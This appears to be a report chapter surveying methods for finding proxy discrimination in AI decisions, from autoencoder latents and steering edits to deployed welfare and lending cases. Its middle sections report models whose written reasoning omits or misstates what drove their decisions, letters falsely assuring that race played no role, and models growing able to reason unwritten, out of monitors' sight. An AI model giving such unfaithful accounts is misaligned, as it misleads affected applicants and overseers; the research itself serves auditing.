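To find an interpretable source for the racial difference, Tripathy and Buckmann applied sparse autoencoders at four layers. They ranked about 16,000 latents per layer by how much each differed between Black and white names after accounting for credit score, income and the other details. None of the top latents had a meaning related to race. The researchers suggest that the information may be spread over many latents, or that the autoencoders may be too small to capture it.

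Autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points learn different latents. When Gadgil and colleagues trained large autoencoders five times each, the average similarity between a latent and its closest match in another run was 0.20 to 0.37, where 1 means an identical pattern. One autoencoder's failure to find a race latent is therefore weak evidence that no autoencoder would find one.

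The input text and the tokens examined may matter too. The medical notes sometimes state race outright, and Ahsan and Wallace took each latent's highest value anywhere in the note. The mortgage applications give only a name, and most of Tripathy and Buckmann's analysis concerns the last token, where the model makes its decision. If they searched for latents only at that token, they could have missed one that fired on the name.

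A test that takes little compute could help decide between the two explanations. An auditor could train one classifier to predict race from all the latents together and another to predict it from the original activations, then test both on new names. If both succeeded, the information about race would be spread over the latents. If only the classifier trained on the activations succeeded, the autoencoder would have lost that information. A third possibility is that the model barely responds to the name, which would leave little proxy use for a witness to show.

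### Latents that predict and latents that matter

A latent can predict a protected attribute, affect the model's output, or do both. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, compared latents that predict the attribute with latents that affect the output in Gemma 2 9B. They asked the model to assign a race to each of 41 professions, such as "engineer" or "janitor", and measured how far its answers were from an even split among four races. They also asked it to assign education levels, and compared those answers with US labour statistics. They then removed up to 100 latents from each layer and measured the bias again.

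| Latents removed | Change in racial bias | Change in education bias |
|---|---|---|
| Those with the most influence on the answer | −34% | +75% |
| Those most correlated with the category | +24% | −31% |
| Only those on both lists | +96% | −5% |

The researchers chose the latents for race using a separate task in which the model matched names to races. After they removed the influential latents, the model still matched 93 percent of names correctly, down from 95 percent, so it had kept most of its knowledge of race. The latents on both lists come closest to the formal definition of a witness, but removing them nearly doubled racial bias.

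The labels of the influential latents contained no racial terms. Shan and Mueller's examples include dates and numbers, programming syntax, and technical terms from scientific writing. They interpret these as signs of formal and academic language, which they think the model uses as a proxy for competence and links to demographic groups. If they are right, a reviewer who read the label "programming syntax" would have no reason to suspect racial bias.

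A simpler possible explanation is that removing the latents made the answers more random, and random answers would count as unbiased because they would be evenly split. The prompts contained no academic prose, only lists of words and an instruction to put each answer on its own line after a hyphen. Latents for code and numbers may have responded to this format. The model's continued success with names counts against this explanation. But when the researchers asked for the race before the word instead of after it, every type of removal increased racial bias. This suggests that the latents have at least as much to do with the task's format as with race.

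In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) also found that, in three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, a classifier could detect stereotyped answers best from the middle layers, but activations influenced the output most in the final layer. The researchers chose latents that distinguished stereotyped answers from others. Of the 139 that had labels in one collection, 123 had one matching the type of stereotype, such as age or disability.

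Ablating individual latents sometimes reduced bias and sometimes increased it. In the collection with the strongest effects, 9.6 percent of the tests showed a significant reduction, compared with about 2.5 percent expected by chance at the usual threshold. In another collection for the same model, only 1.8 percent did. For disability, ablation increased bias on average in one collection and reduced it in another. A reviewer therefore can't infer from a label that matches a stereotype whether removing the latent would reduce bias.

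### Letting a person choose

Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT) to correct models that rely on an irrelevant cue. The method keeps the 2017 division of labour between software and a human reviewer. Suppose a model has to tell nurses from doctors and has learned to use gender. The software produces a graph of the latents that affect the model's answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* describes how a person then inspects the graph and removes the latents that respond to irrelevant cues, such as feminine pronouns.

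Later researchers automated the human step so that they could use the task to compare autoencoders. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses one such benchmark, in which a high score means that the autoencoder has isolated the unwanted attribute in its own latents. Gadgil and colleagues used a version with short biographies. They trained a classifier on a set in which, for example, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They removed the 20 latents that contributed most to predicting gender, then tested the classifier on a balanced set:

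score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

A score of 1 would mean that removing the latents worked as well as training on balanced data. The best score across four pairs of professions was 0.066. If the original classifier were 60 percent accurate and training on balanced data raised that to 90 percent, even the best score would mean that removing the latents raised accuracy only to 62 percent.

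These results come from a very small model, and they do not show how well a person would have chosen the latents. Duplicate latents may be one reason for the low scores. Combining eight separately trained autoencoders gave worse results than using a single large one, possibly because the combination contained many near-copies of the same gender latents and removing 20 left the rest in place. A human reviewer would face the same problem, which resembles the difficulty Datta and colleagues had with a proxy split into many weak pieces.

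The automated version also lacks what made SHIFT relevant to reviewers. It requires data labelled by gender, someone must decide in advance that gender is the problem, and it doesn't test whether anyone can understand the latents.

### An edit that nobody has to read

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) reduced bias in language models without looking for a readable latent. They gave the models real résumés with different names and asked whether to interview each candidate. When instructed to avoid bias, the models treated racial and gender groups almost equally. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company or a requirement to accept only the top 10 percent, the models consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, by up to 12 percentage points. The models'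 written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

For the open models, the researchers calculated the average difference in activations between Black and white candidates at each layer, rescaled it and turned it into a direction, u. They did the same for gender. They then edited the activations, v, for every token:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

The product v·u measures how far the activations lie along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The edit moves every candidate to that midpoint and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1 point. Scores on a general knowledge test fell only slightly for most models, by 0.1 to 1.1 points for three of them, but by 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B.

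The edit also worked on a proxy for race. In another test, the researchers removed the names from the résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network to each one. Some candidates had attended Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, and others Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. The edit greatly reduced this gap, even though the researchers had derived the edit from examples that did not involve these colleges. This is good evidence that the models inferred something like race from the college and used it. It is also evidence that racial information can lie largely along one direction in the activations even when no single latent represents it.

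The direction therefore at least roughly meets both conditions for a witness, since it separates the groups and changing it changes the decisions. But it consists of thousands of numbers at each layer, and a short name for it could be wrong. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) derived steering directions for several qualities that employers value, including reliability, adaptability and motivation, and found that most were very similar. A researcher who steered a model towards "adaptability" could not be sure that adaptability was the quality affecting its decisions.

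Whether a reviewer needs to understand the direction depends on what they have to decide. If an employer has already ruled that race must not affect who gets an interview, the reviewer can, without understanding the direction, compare the gaps before and after the edit and check how much the edit reduces accuracy.

Some proxies may also have a legitimate use, as income does in a lending model even though it is a proxy for health. An edit that removed everything associated with health might also remove information about the applicant's ability to repay. A reviewer would have to know what the removed direction contained to decide whether that was acceptable. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can signal prestige and region as well as race, and one cannot tell from the edit how much of each it removes.

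An edit also corrects only the attributes that someone thought to include. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) tested 29 language models and found that they favoured female and Black candidates, as in the résumé experiment, but penalised disabled ones. An employer who edited out race and gender could close both gaps without discovering the penalty for disability.

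## Explanations that models give in words

Language models can write about a decision in words, which a lay reader might be able to judge even without being able to judge a direction in the activations. The text may be a model's own reasoning, a description of its activations, or a letter that explains another model's prediction. Any of these can read well and still omit or misstate a proxy, so researchers have to check them against evidence from outside the text.

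### What a model leaves out of its reasoning

Many language models write a chain of thought, the reasoning that comes before the answer. It looks like a ready-made witness, but in the clinical steering experiment the models' reasoning did not mention race even when steering the race latent had changed the answers. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built software that looks for such omissions. It needs only black-box access, and nobody has to name an attribute in advance. For loan applications, it works like this:

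1. Sort the applications into ten groups of similar texts and take three from each group.
2. Show these 30 applications to a language model, without any decisions, and ask which attributes might affect the outcome.
3. Write two versions of each application for every proposed attribute, one that promotes the attribute and one that removes or reverses it. A second language model discards attributes whose versions differ in other ways too.
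4. Run the model under test on both versions and collect the applications on which its two decisions differ.
5. Test whether changes in one direction significantly outnumber changes in the other, with a correction for the number of attributes.
6. Read the reasoning in the cases where the decision changed. If more than 30 percent of them cite the attribute as a reason, drop it. Report the rest.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved one of two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, and rejected the other. Its reasoning discussed the same debt-to-income ratio both times. It treated the ratio as an insurmountable problem when it rejected the application, and as outweighed by good credit when it approved it. A reader who saw only one of these explanations would have found a sensible financial reason in it. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants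 from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

The researchers tested seven models from 2025 on hiring, lending and university admissions. The table lists the effects that the models' reasoning mostly left out.

| Task | Favoured applicants | Models | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–5.1 |
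| Hiring | People with Black-sounding names or similar cues | Gemma 3 12B, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish speakers | QwQ-32B | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | Gemma 3 12B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Ethnic minorities | QwQ-32B, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loans | Religious minorities | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 |
| Loans | Proficient English speakers | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1–4.8 |
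| Loans | People who write formally | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B | 3.3–4.4 |
| Admissions | Women | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B | 2.6–6.0 |
| Admissions | Ethnic minorities | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

The overall pattern is more reliable than any single entry, because a third of the effects have 95 percent confidence intervals that include zero. In a test with known biases, the software detected 34 of the 40 that the researchers had instructed a model to apply secretly. It also correctly dropped all 40 that they had instructed the model to state openly.

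A model can be missing from a row and still have the bias. Grok 4.1 Fast has no entry under admissions mainly because it wrote about applicants' backgrounds so often that the software dropped 87 percent of the attributes. One of its notes reads "Demographics: Shanice (likely underrepresented minority based on name)". This line would help a reviewer because it shows the model inferring race from a name. In loan decisions, however, Grok called such factors "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The paper's definition counts such a dismissal as a mention. If changing the attribute changes the decision, the dismissal is false and could mislead a reader more than saying nothing would.

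Like a feature chart, the software measures influence but not association. QwQ-32B's preference for Spanish speakers could be a preference for Hispanic applicants. A follow-up test suggested an ethnic or cultural component beyond speaking several languages, but a reviewer could not infer that from the effect size alone. The software also looks only for unstated reasons, so it can miss a proxy that a model states openly. If a model's reasoning gave attendance at Bryn Mawr as a ground for rejection, the software would drop the college because the model had mentioned it. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their check does not count a mention of a proxy as a mention of the attribute behind it.

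Step 5 would also miss the masked retailer, because changing the purchase reverses decisions equally often in each direction. Some changes probably also cancelled out in the religion test. The significance level that Arcuschin and colleagues report implies that about 350 of the 2,500 decisions changed, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the software ran each version only once. But the net figure of 3.7 percentage points could still understate how often religion mattered.

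### Reasoning that models no longer need to write

Written reasoning is most informative when a model cannot reach its answer without it. Recent models can do more without writing anything down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that a model is better at reasoning without a chain of thought if its base model is better at predicting ordinary text, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with text prediction. Developers try to improve text prediction anyway, so models will probably do more of their reasoning unwritten.

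The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this ability before models are released. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models open to oversight are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. According to a Chinese news report on the research, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models.

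Making a loan decision from a page of facts is much easier than solving a 40-minute mathematics problem. Even the older models could presumably have done it without writing any reasoning, so the text that accompanies such a decision may be a justification rather than a record of how the model reached it. Written reasoning can also be incomplete when the model does need it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes which steps a model took from why it gave its answer. For example, a model might have to write out a debt calculation to get it right and still not mention that the applicant's name affected how it judged the result.

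Written reasoning is still useful evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that monitoring it can be far more effective at detecting misbehaviour than monitoring actions and outputs alone. A reviewer who finds a proxy cited in the reasoning has a good lead to test, but finding none reveals little about whether the model used one.

### Turning activations into sentences

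A description of the activations might reveal what the reasoning omits. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method for this at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. A sparse autoencoder turns activations into latents that somebody then has to label. A natural language autoencoder turns them directly into text:

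1. Take the activations, h, of the model under study at one token and one layer.
2. Insert h into the prompt of a second copy of the model, the verbaliser, in place of one token. The verbaliser writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
3. Give only the description to a third copy, the reconstructor, which produces an estimate, ĥ, of the original activations.
4. Adjust the verbaliser and the reconstructor to reduce the squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖².

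The measure of success is the share of variation that the round trip preserves:

share explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean)

The copies were first trained on another Claude model's summaries of ordinary texts, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. The full training then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

A high score does not prove that each sentence is true. Suppose a model reads an application from a Bryn Mawr graduate, and its activations represent "small liberal arts college" but nothing about gender. The verbaliser might write that the applicant went to Smith College. The reconstructor would turn this into activations for a small liberal arts college, which are close to the original, so the false sentence would score well. Training rewards the match between activations, whether or not the text is true. In some early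 runs without the practice summaries, the match kept improving while the text degenerated into gibberish.

A worse error for a proxy search would be for the verbaliser to state something true that the model under study had not inferred. The verbaliser is itself a language model, so it could add "the applicant is a woman" from its own knowledge of Bryn Mawr. A reviewer would then wrongly conclude that the model had used a proxy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser could in principle infer more than the activations contain.

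Rephrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French barely reduced the score, so the two copies were apparently not passing information through a hidden code. But the descriptions contained false claims about the input at what the paper calls "a substantial rate", which stayed about the same throughout training. For example, one description produced from a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text did not mention. Claims were more often true when they concerned the general theme rather than details, or when they recurred at several tokens. On average, deleting a true claim reduced the score more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were false.

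The researchers therefore looked for themes in the descriptions. A theme can be too broad for a reviewer, who needs to know whether the model reacted to the applicant's education in general or specifically to a women's college.

Other experiments tested whether the descriptions capture something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 usually completed a couplet about a carrot with the word "rabbit". The researchers took the description of its activations at the end of the first line and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

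The case closest to proxy use comes from a bug in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer and before any plausible cue, and suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The team later found training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The model had apparently guessed the user's first language, which the user never stated, and acted on the guess. But the researchers were tracing a bug across five conversations and did not measure how well the guess matched users' real first languages.

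The descriptions can also reveal users' gender when the context implies it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not test whether the descriptions can identify a proxy in a decision about a person, but an auditor could do so with existing tools. The auditor could train a model to penalise women's colleges, then count how often the descriptions mention gender for female and male applicants to estimate association. The auditor could then change "woman" to "man" in the descriptions, rebuild the activations as in the rabbit experiment, and see how many decisions changed. Since the edit in the rabbit experiment changed the rhyme only half of the time, a decision that stayed the same would be weak evidence that gender had no influence.

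Missing a real influence is a serious risk. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a contest in which an automated auditor had to find the hidden motive behind a model's odd behaviour. With the descriptions, and without access to the training data, it succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent when it had other tools. The descriptions helped, but the auditor still failed in at least 85 percent of attempts. The choice of layer also mattered, because descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual quirks but not the motive that connected them.

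The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each token it examines, so the researchers consider it impractical to examine every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. A reviewer could therefore study a few loan applications in full, but probably not a lender's whole portfolio.

### Asking questions about activations

A reviewer who already suspects that a model uses gender might prefer to ask about it. Activation oracles, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced in December 2025, are models that answer questions about activations. Researchers train an oracle on activations paired with questions whose answers they know from the original text. The oracle then receives new activations and a question, such as which language the text is in, and writes an answer.

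The question can influence an oracle's answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that rewording a question could raise or lower their scores by 10 percent. The oracles also gave confident but made-up explanations. When asked about a response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, one produced an unrelated theory about memorable brand names. If a reviewer asked whether a lending model had treated an applicant as a woman, the oracle's answer could come from the question alone. An unprompted mention of gender would be stronger evidence. The paper's oracle experiments did not involve proxy use.

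In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team judged tools that turn activations into text to be useful but not reliable enough to serve as a primary defence. Anthropic advises using independent methods to confirm what the descriptions suggest before fully trusting it. A reviewer could use these tools to decide which proxies to test for.

### Letters about another model's prediction

Many decisions about credit or jobs come from models such as random forests, which produce no written reasoning. Companies increasingly use a language model to turn a feature attribution into a readable letter. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) tested how accurate such letters are and whether they differ between social groups.

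The researchers trained random forests, without the protected attributes, on four datasets covering German credit applicants, Saudi employees, Portuguese students and American law students. From each dataset they took 100 people with an unfavourable prediction. Five language models then wrote a letter to each person. The prompt contained the person's profile, the three features with the largest Shapley values, and a statement that the prediction had not used the protected attributes. One version of the prompt also included those attributes, another omitted them, and a third changed the value of one.

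The table shows the results with the attributes disclosed. The last column gives the average share of a dataset's protected attributes that a letter mentioned, not the share of letters that mentioned one.

| Language model | Feature values correct | Direction of effect correct | Order of importance correct | Protected attributes mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 6.8% |
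| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 2.2% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 1.1% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 1.3% |

Outside the student data, 45 of the 46 mentions were assurances that the prediction had not used the attribute. Most came from Claude's letters to law school applicants, and a quarter of those letters contained one. A typical example reads "your gender and race played no role in this decision".

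That sentence goes further than the prompt, which established only that gender and race were not among the model's inputs. The letter says that they played no role, which would be wrong if another input served as a proxy for either of them. The language model could not have checked for a proxy from one person's profile and three Shapley values, because neither shows how a feature relates to race across all applicants.

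Among the 100 employees in the Saudi sample, 69 percent of those aged 21 to 30 had one to five years of work experience, compared with 16 percent of the older ones. Experience therefore has an association of about 0.13 with age, slightly stronger than that of the hidden marital status proxy that Datta and colleagues found. In the random forest, one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour. Van den Bulck and colleagues did not look for proxy use, but these figures suggest it. A reviewer might well accept it, because experience plausibly affects whether an employee will leave. But an employee who reads that age played no role would not know that there was possible proxy use to judge.

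Whether applicants received the assurance depended on race. Claude included it in 38 percent of letters to non-white law applicants and 12 percent of letters to white ones. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white and changed nothing else, the share fell from 38 to 10 percent. The assurance also took up space in letters limited to 250 words. Letters with it mentioned 10.7 percent of the features outside the top three, compared with 23.6 percent for letters without it. Non-white applicants, who had the most reason to ask about a proxy for race, were therefore more likely to get a denial in place of details that might have revealed one.

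Some letters contained the opposite error, an explanation based on an attribute that the prediction had not used. GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 28 percent of its letters to students in poor health and in 2 percent of those to other students. Nearly half of these mentions presented health as a factor in the outcome.

Errors about ordinary features can also hide a proxy. GPT-4o mini wrongly described one to five years of experience as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 letters, apparently because it expected employers to prefer longer experience. It correctly stated the direction of the most important feature's effect for 34 percent of employees aged 21 to 30 and 67 percent of older ones. Changing the age in the prompt made almost no difference, so the errors came from the experience figures, not the age label. A young employee would have learned that experience mattered but been told the opposite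 of its actual effect.

Withholding the protected attributes from the language model removed nearly all of the assurances, but not the false statements about features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 avoided most of these false statements, and with the attributes withheld, their letters did not differ significantly between groups. Such letters would be more accurate, but they would still not show that a feature is a proxy. Nobody has shown them to applicants yet, and the earlier experiments with lay readers suggest that a fluent explanation could make an unfair decision easier to accept.

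A company could give the language model a finished sentence that states the link. For the Saudi employees, it could read: "We did not use your age, but we used your years of experience, and employees under 31 are about four times as likely as older ones to have between one and five." The company would need to check that the language model did not change the sentence, since GPT-4o mini sometimes replaced an employee's real details with more typical ones. For some people who had received outside job offers, it wrote that they had "had limited external offers".

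## Evidence from deployed systems and legal duties to explain

Four institutions have had to answer for models that may have used proxies in decisions about students, welfare recipients and borrowers. None was a language model. Two were simple enough for almost anyone to read, and a third was designed to be readable, but their unequal treatment of groups was revealed mostly by statistics on outcomes.

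| Institution | Model | What reviewers could examine | Feature identified | Who judged it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch student-finance agency | Profile with three features | The profile, and counts by migration background | Type of education, age, distance from parents | Consultants, an audit foundation, the minister | Apology, €61 million in compensation |
| City of Rotterdam | Machine-learning model | Code, training data and model | Language skill | Journalists | The city stopped using the model |
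| City of Amsterdam | Additive model with 15 features | Code, documentation and error counts by group | None | The city, then journalists | The city shelved the pilot |
| Earnest, a US lender | Scorecard with hand-picked weights | Company records and messages | Average default rate of the applicant's college | State attorney general | $2.5 million settlement, ban on the feature |

### The Dutch student-finance profile

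Dutch students who live away from their parents can get about €200 a month more in grants, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). From 2012 to 2023, the student-finance agency DUO used a risk profile to help decide whose grants to check. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the profile used only type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents got higher risk scores. The profile scored more than 350,000 students, and for over ten years nobody noticed that it disadvantaged students with a non-European migration background.

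Anyone at the agency could have read the profile and seen how each feature affected the score, but not how those features related to migration background, because the agency had no figures on it. After claims of discrimination, the education minister halted the algorithm and commissioned an investigation by the consultancy PwC, which found indirect discrimination. The early evidence on students' backgrounds came partly from their surnames. The national statistics office later gave actual counts to Algorithm Audit, a foundation that reviews algorithms. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that the minister then told parliament the bias seemed "even more pronounced than we thought".

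In European law, indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. An institution can justify such a rule if it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. In an earlier case about Spanish pensions, the EU's top court found that a rule about part-time work discriminated indirectly because more than 80 percent of part-time workers were women. The court used a one-way measure, as Sharma does.

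Many organisations can't get counts like those from the statistics office, so Holstege and colleagues tested a method that does not need them:

1. Start with all students in one group, and record whom the profile rated high risk.
2. Find the group whose members' ratings vary most, and split it in two according to the students' characteristics.
3. Repeat this for a fixed number of rounds.
4. Using students left out of the earlier steps, test whether the group with the most high-risk ratings differs significantly from everyone else.

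The group this method singled out had more vocational students, more students living near their parents, and more aged 15 to 18 or 25 to 50. The researchers then used the official counts to confirm that these characteristics matched those of the students the profile had disadvantaged. But a method that sorts students by the profile's own features will tend to find the same patterns the profile already contains. The agency already knew that vocational students living near their parents got higher scores, while the link to migration background was found through the official counts. Holstege and colleagues present their tool only as a starting point for human experts.

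### Welfare models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to score welfare recipients for possible fraud, and investigated those with the highest scores. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED used freedom of information laws to obtain the code, the training data and the model, which gave them full white-box access. According to the web page *rotterdam risk score*, the model appeared to discriminate by gender and by language skill, which can be a proxy for ethnicity. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam said it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

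It is unclear whether the journalists' findings ended the system. The web page gives 2021 as its last year of use, two years before the journalists published. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, by van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, says the city discontinued it in 2023 after the journalists' report. The paper also argues that officials could have identified the biases before using the model by examining its categories and their history in Dutch welfare policy. That check would be easy for a feature such as language skill, whose name already suggests a link to ethnicity, but not for a combination of ordinary features.

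Amsterdam made a serious effort to do better with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, the additive model that performed nearly as well as opaque ones in the comparison of readable models. It used 15 features, which did not include gender or ethnicity, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. An investigator could then ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city also consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

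Before using the model for real decisions, the city ran it on recent applications and had staff check the ones it flagged. The first version was biased against applicants with a migration background. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for that version:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share wrongly flagged | 17.7% | 13.7% |
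| Share wrongly flagged among those who did not need investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and Dutch applicants by the fourth. The city chose the second measure because needless investigations can harm applicants, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly.

The figures imply that 60 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 47 percent of Dutch applicants were labelled in the data as needing investigation. When these shares differ, no model that makes wrong flags can equalise all four measures. If the second row were equal, the third could not be, because it divides the same number by a different share of each group. A more accurate model could still narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it says that reducing one gap always widens another.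 Bias may partly explain the difference between 60 and 47 percent, because the model learned from past investigations, and caseworkers may have been quicker to suspect non-Dutch applicants.

These gaps were large enough for the city to retrain the model, but they would look negligible on Datta and colleagues' measure of association. If the two groups were equal in size, the association between nationality and being flagged would be only about 0.01.

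The city's choice of an additive model gave it an unusually good chance of finding the features responsible for the bias. In such a model, the gap in average scores between two groups is exactly the sum of the gaps in each feature's average contribution. The city could have calculated each of the 15 features' average contribution for non-Dutch and Dutch applicants and shown a reviewer the largest differences. Lighthouse Reports describes no such breakdown and does not trace the bias to any feature.

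The city instead changed the weight of each case in the training data. Among applicants who needed investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to the others, and it did the reverse among applicants who did not need investigation. This weakens the link between nationality and the outcome in the data, so a proxy for nationality becomes less useful to the model. On the test data, the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, which shows that repairing a model for one attribute can make it worse for another.

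In a live pilot from June to August 2023, the bias reversed. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and was hardly better than the old process at finding applications that needed one. The city shelved it in November. The model probably flagged too many applicants because over half of its training cases needed investigation, whereas the old process flagged only about 7 percent of recipients. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal harder to explain.

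Data protection law prevented the city from giving the journalists records of individual applicants. Instead, the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and returned error counts for eight demographic groups. The journalists had to trust the city's numbers, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. Such counts can reveal that a model treats groups differently, but to find out which feature was responsible, the journalists would have needed the city to run further tests on each feature.

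### A lender's scorecard

The lender Earnest, whose drop-down menu produced wrong reasons for refusals, had built its scorecard by hand. Its staff chose the variables and weights, so they knew from the start that the model used the average default rate of the applicant's college. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges that the company never tested its models for unequal effects. Company policy required staff to certify to the compliance officer that each new criterion met fair lending rules, but the officer never received a certificate, so the staff's knowledge of the model did not reach the officer.

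Earnest stopped using the variable in that model in 2017. The Attorney General alleges that Earnest later designed a model for new student loans at least partly to replicate the earlier model's decisions. Doing so could have carried the variable's effect over to the new model.

Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically rejected applicants who were not citizens and had no green card. The Attorney General alleges that this risked unequal outcomes by national origin. The possible proxy here was a written rule, not something a model had learned.

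The settlement bans Earnest from using the default rate or a variable for school rank in any of its models. It also requires the company to have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models, checks the accuracy of every reason it gives, and tests for discrimination each year. The annual tests could reveal the effect of any substitute for the two banned variables. The data that Earnest must keep for each application does not include race, so the company will presumably have to estimate race for these tests.

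This is the only one of the four cases in which a reviewer named a single feature and had it removed. The objection still rested on an alleged racial gap in outcomes, which Earnest denied and no court ruled on. No reviewer in the four cases received a witness in the 2017 sense.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit too low. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the rating it sent her suggested that she was creditworthy. The case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) that people have a right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

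The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so it must be faithful. It must also be concise and easy to understand, and the person must be able to tell which of their data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, and a company can't avoid the duty by pointing to the complexity of its model. The court added that it might be enough to give a counterfactual, telling the person how far different data would have changed the result.

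Under this ruling, the lender in the women's college example would have to tell the applicant that it had used her college, though it might be able to choose to give the counterfactual about income. The ruling does not require the lender to add that the college is a proxy for gender.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the customer to receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The list was meant to let her check the explanation. If it had also included other people's characteristics, she could have looked for a proxy.

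The ruling concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. Amsterdam's model only selected applications for a person to investigate, so this right might not have covered it.

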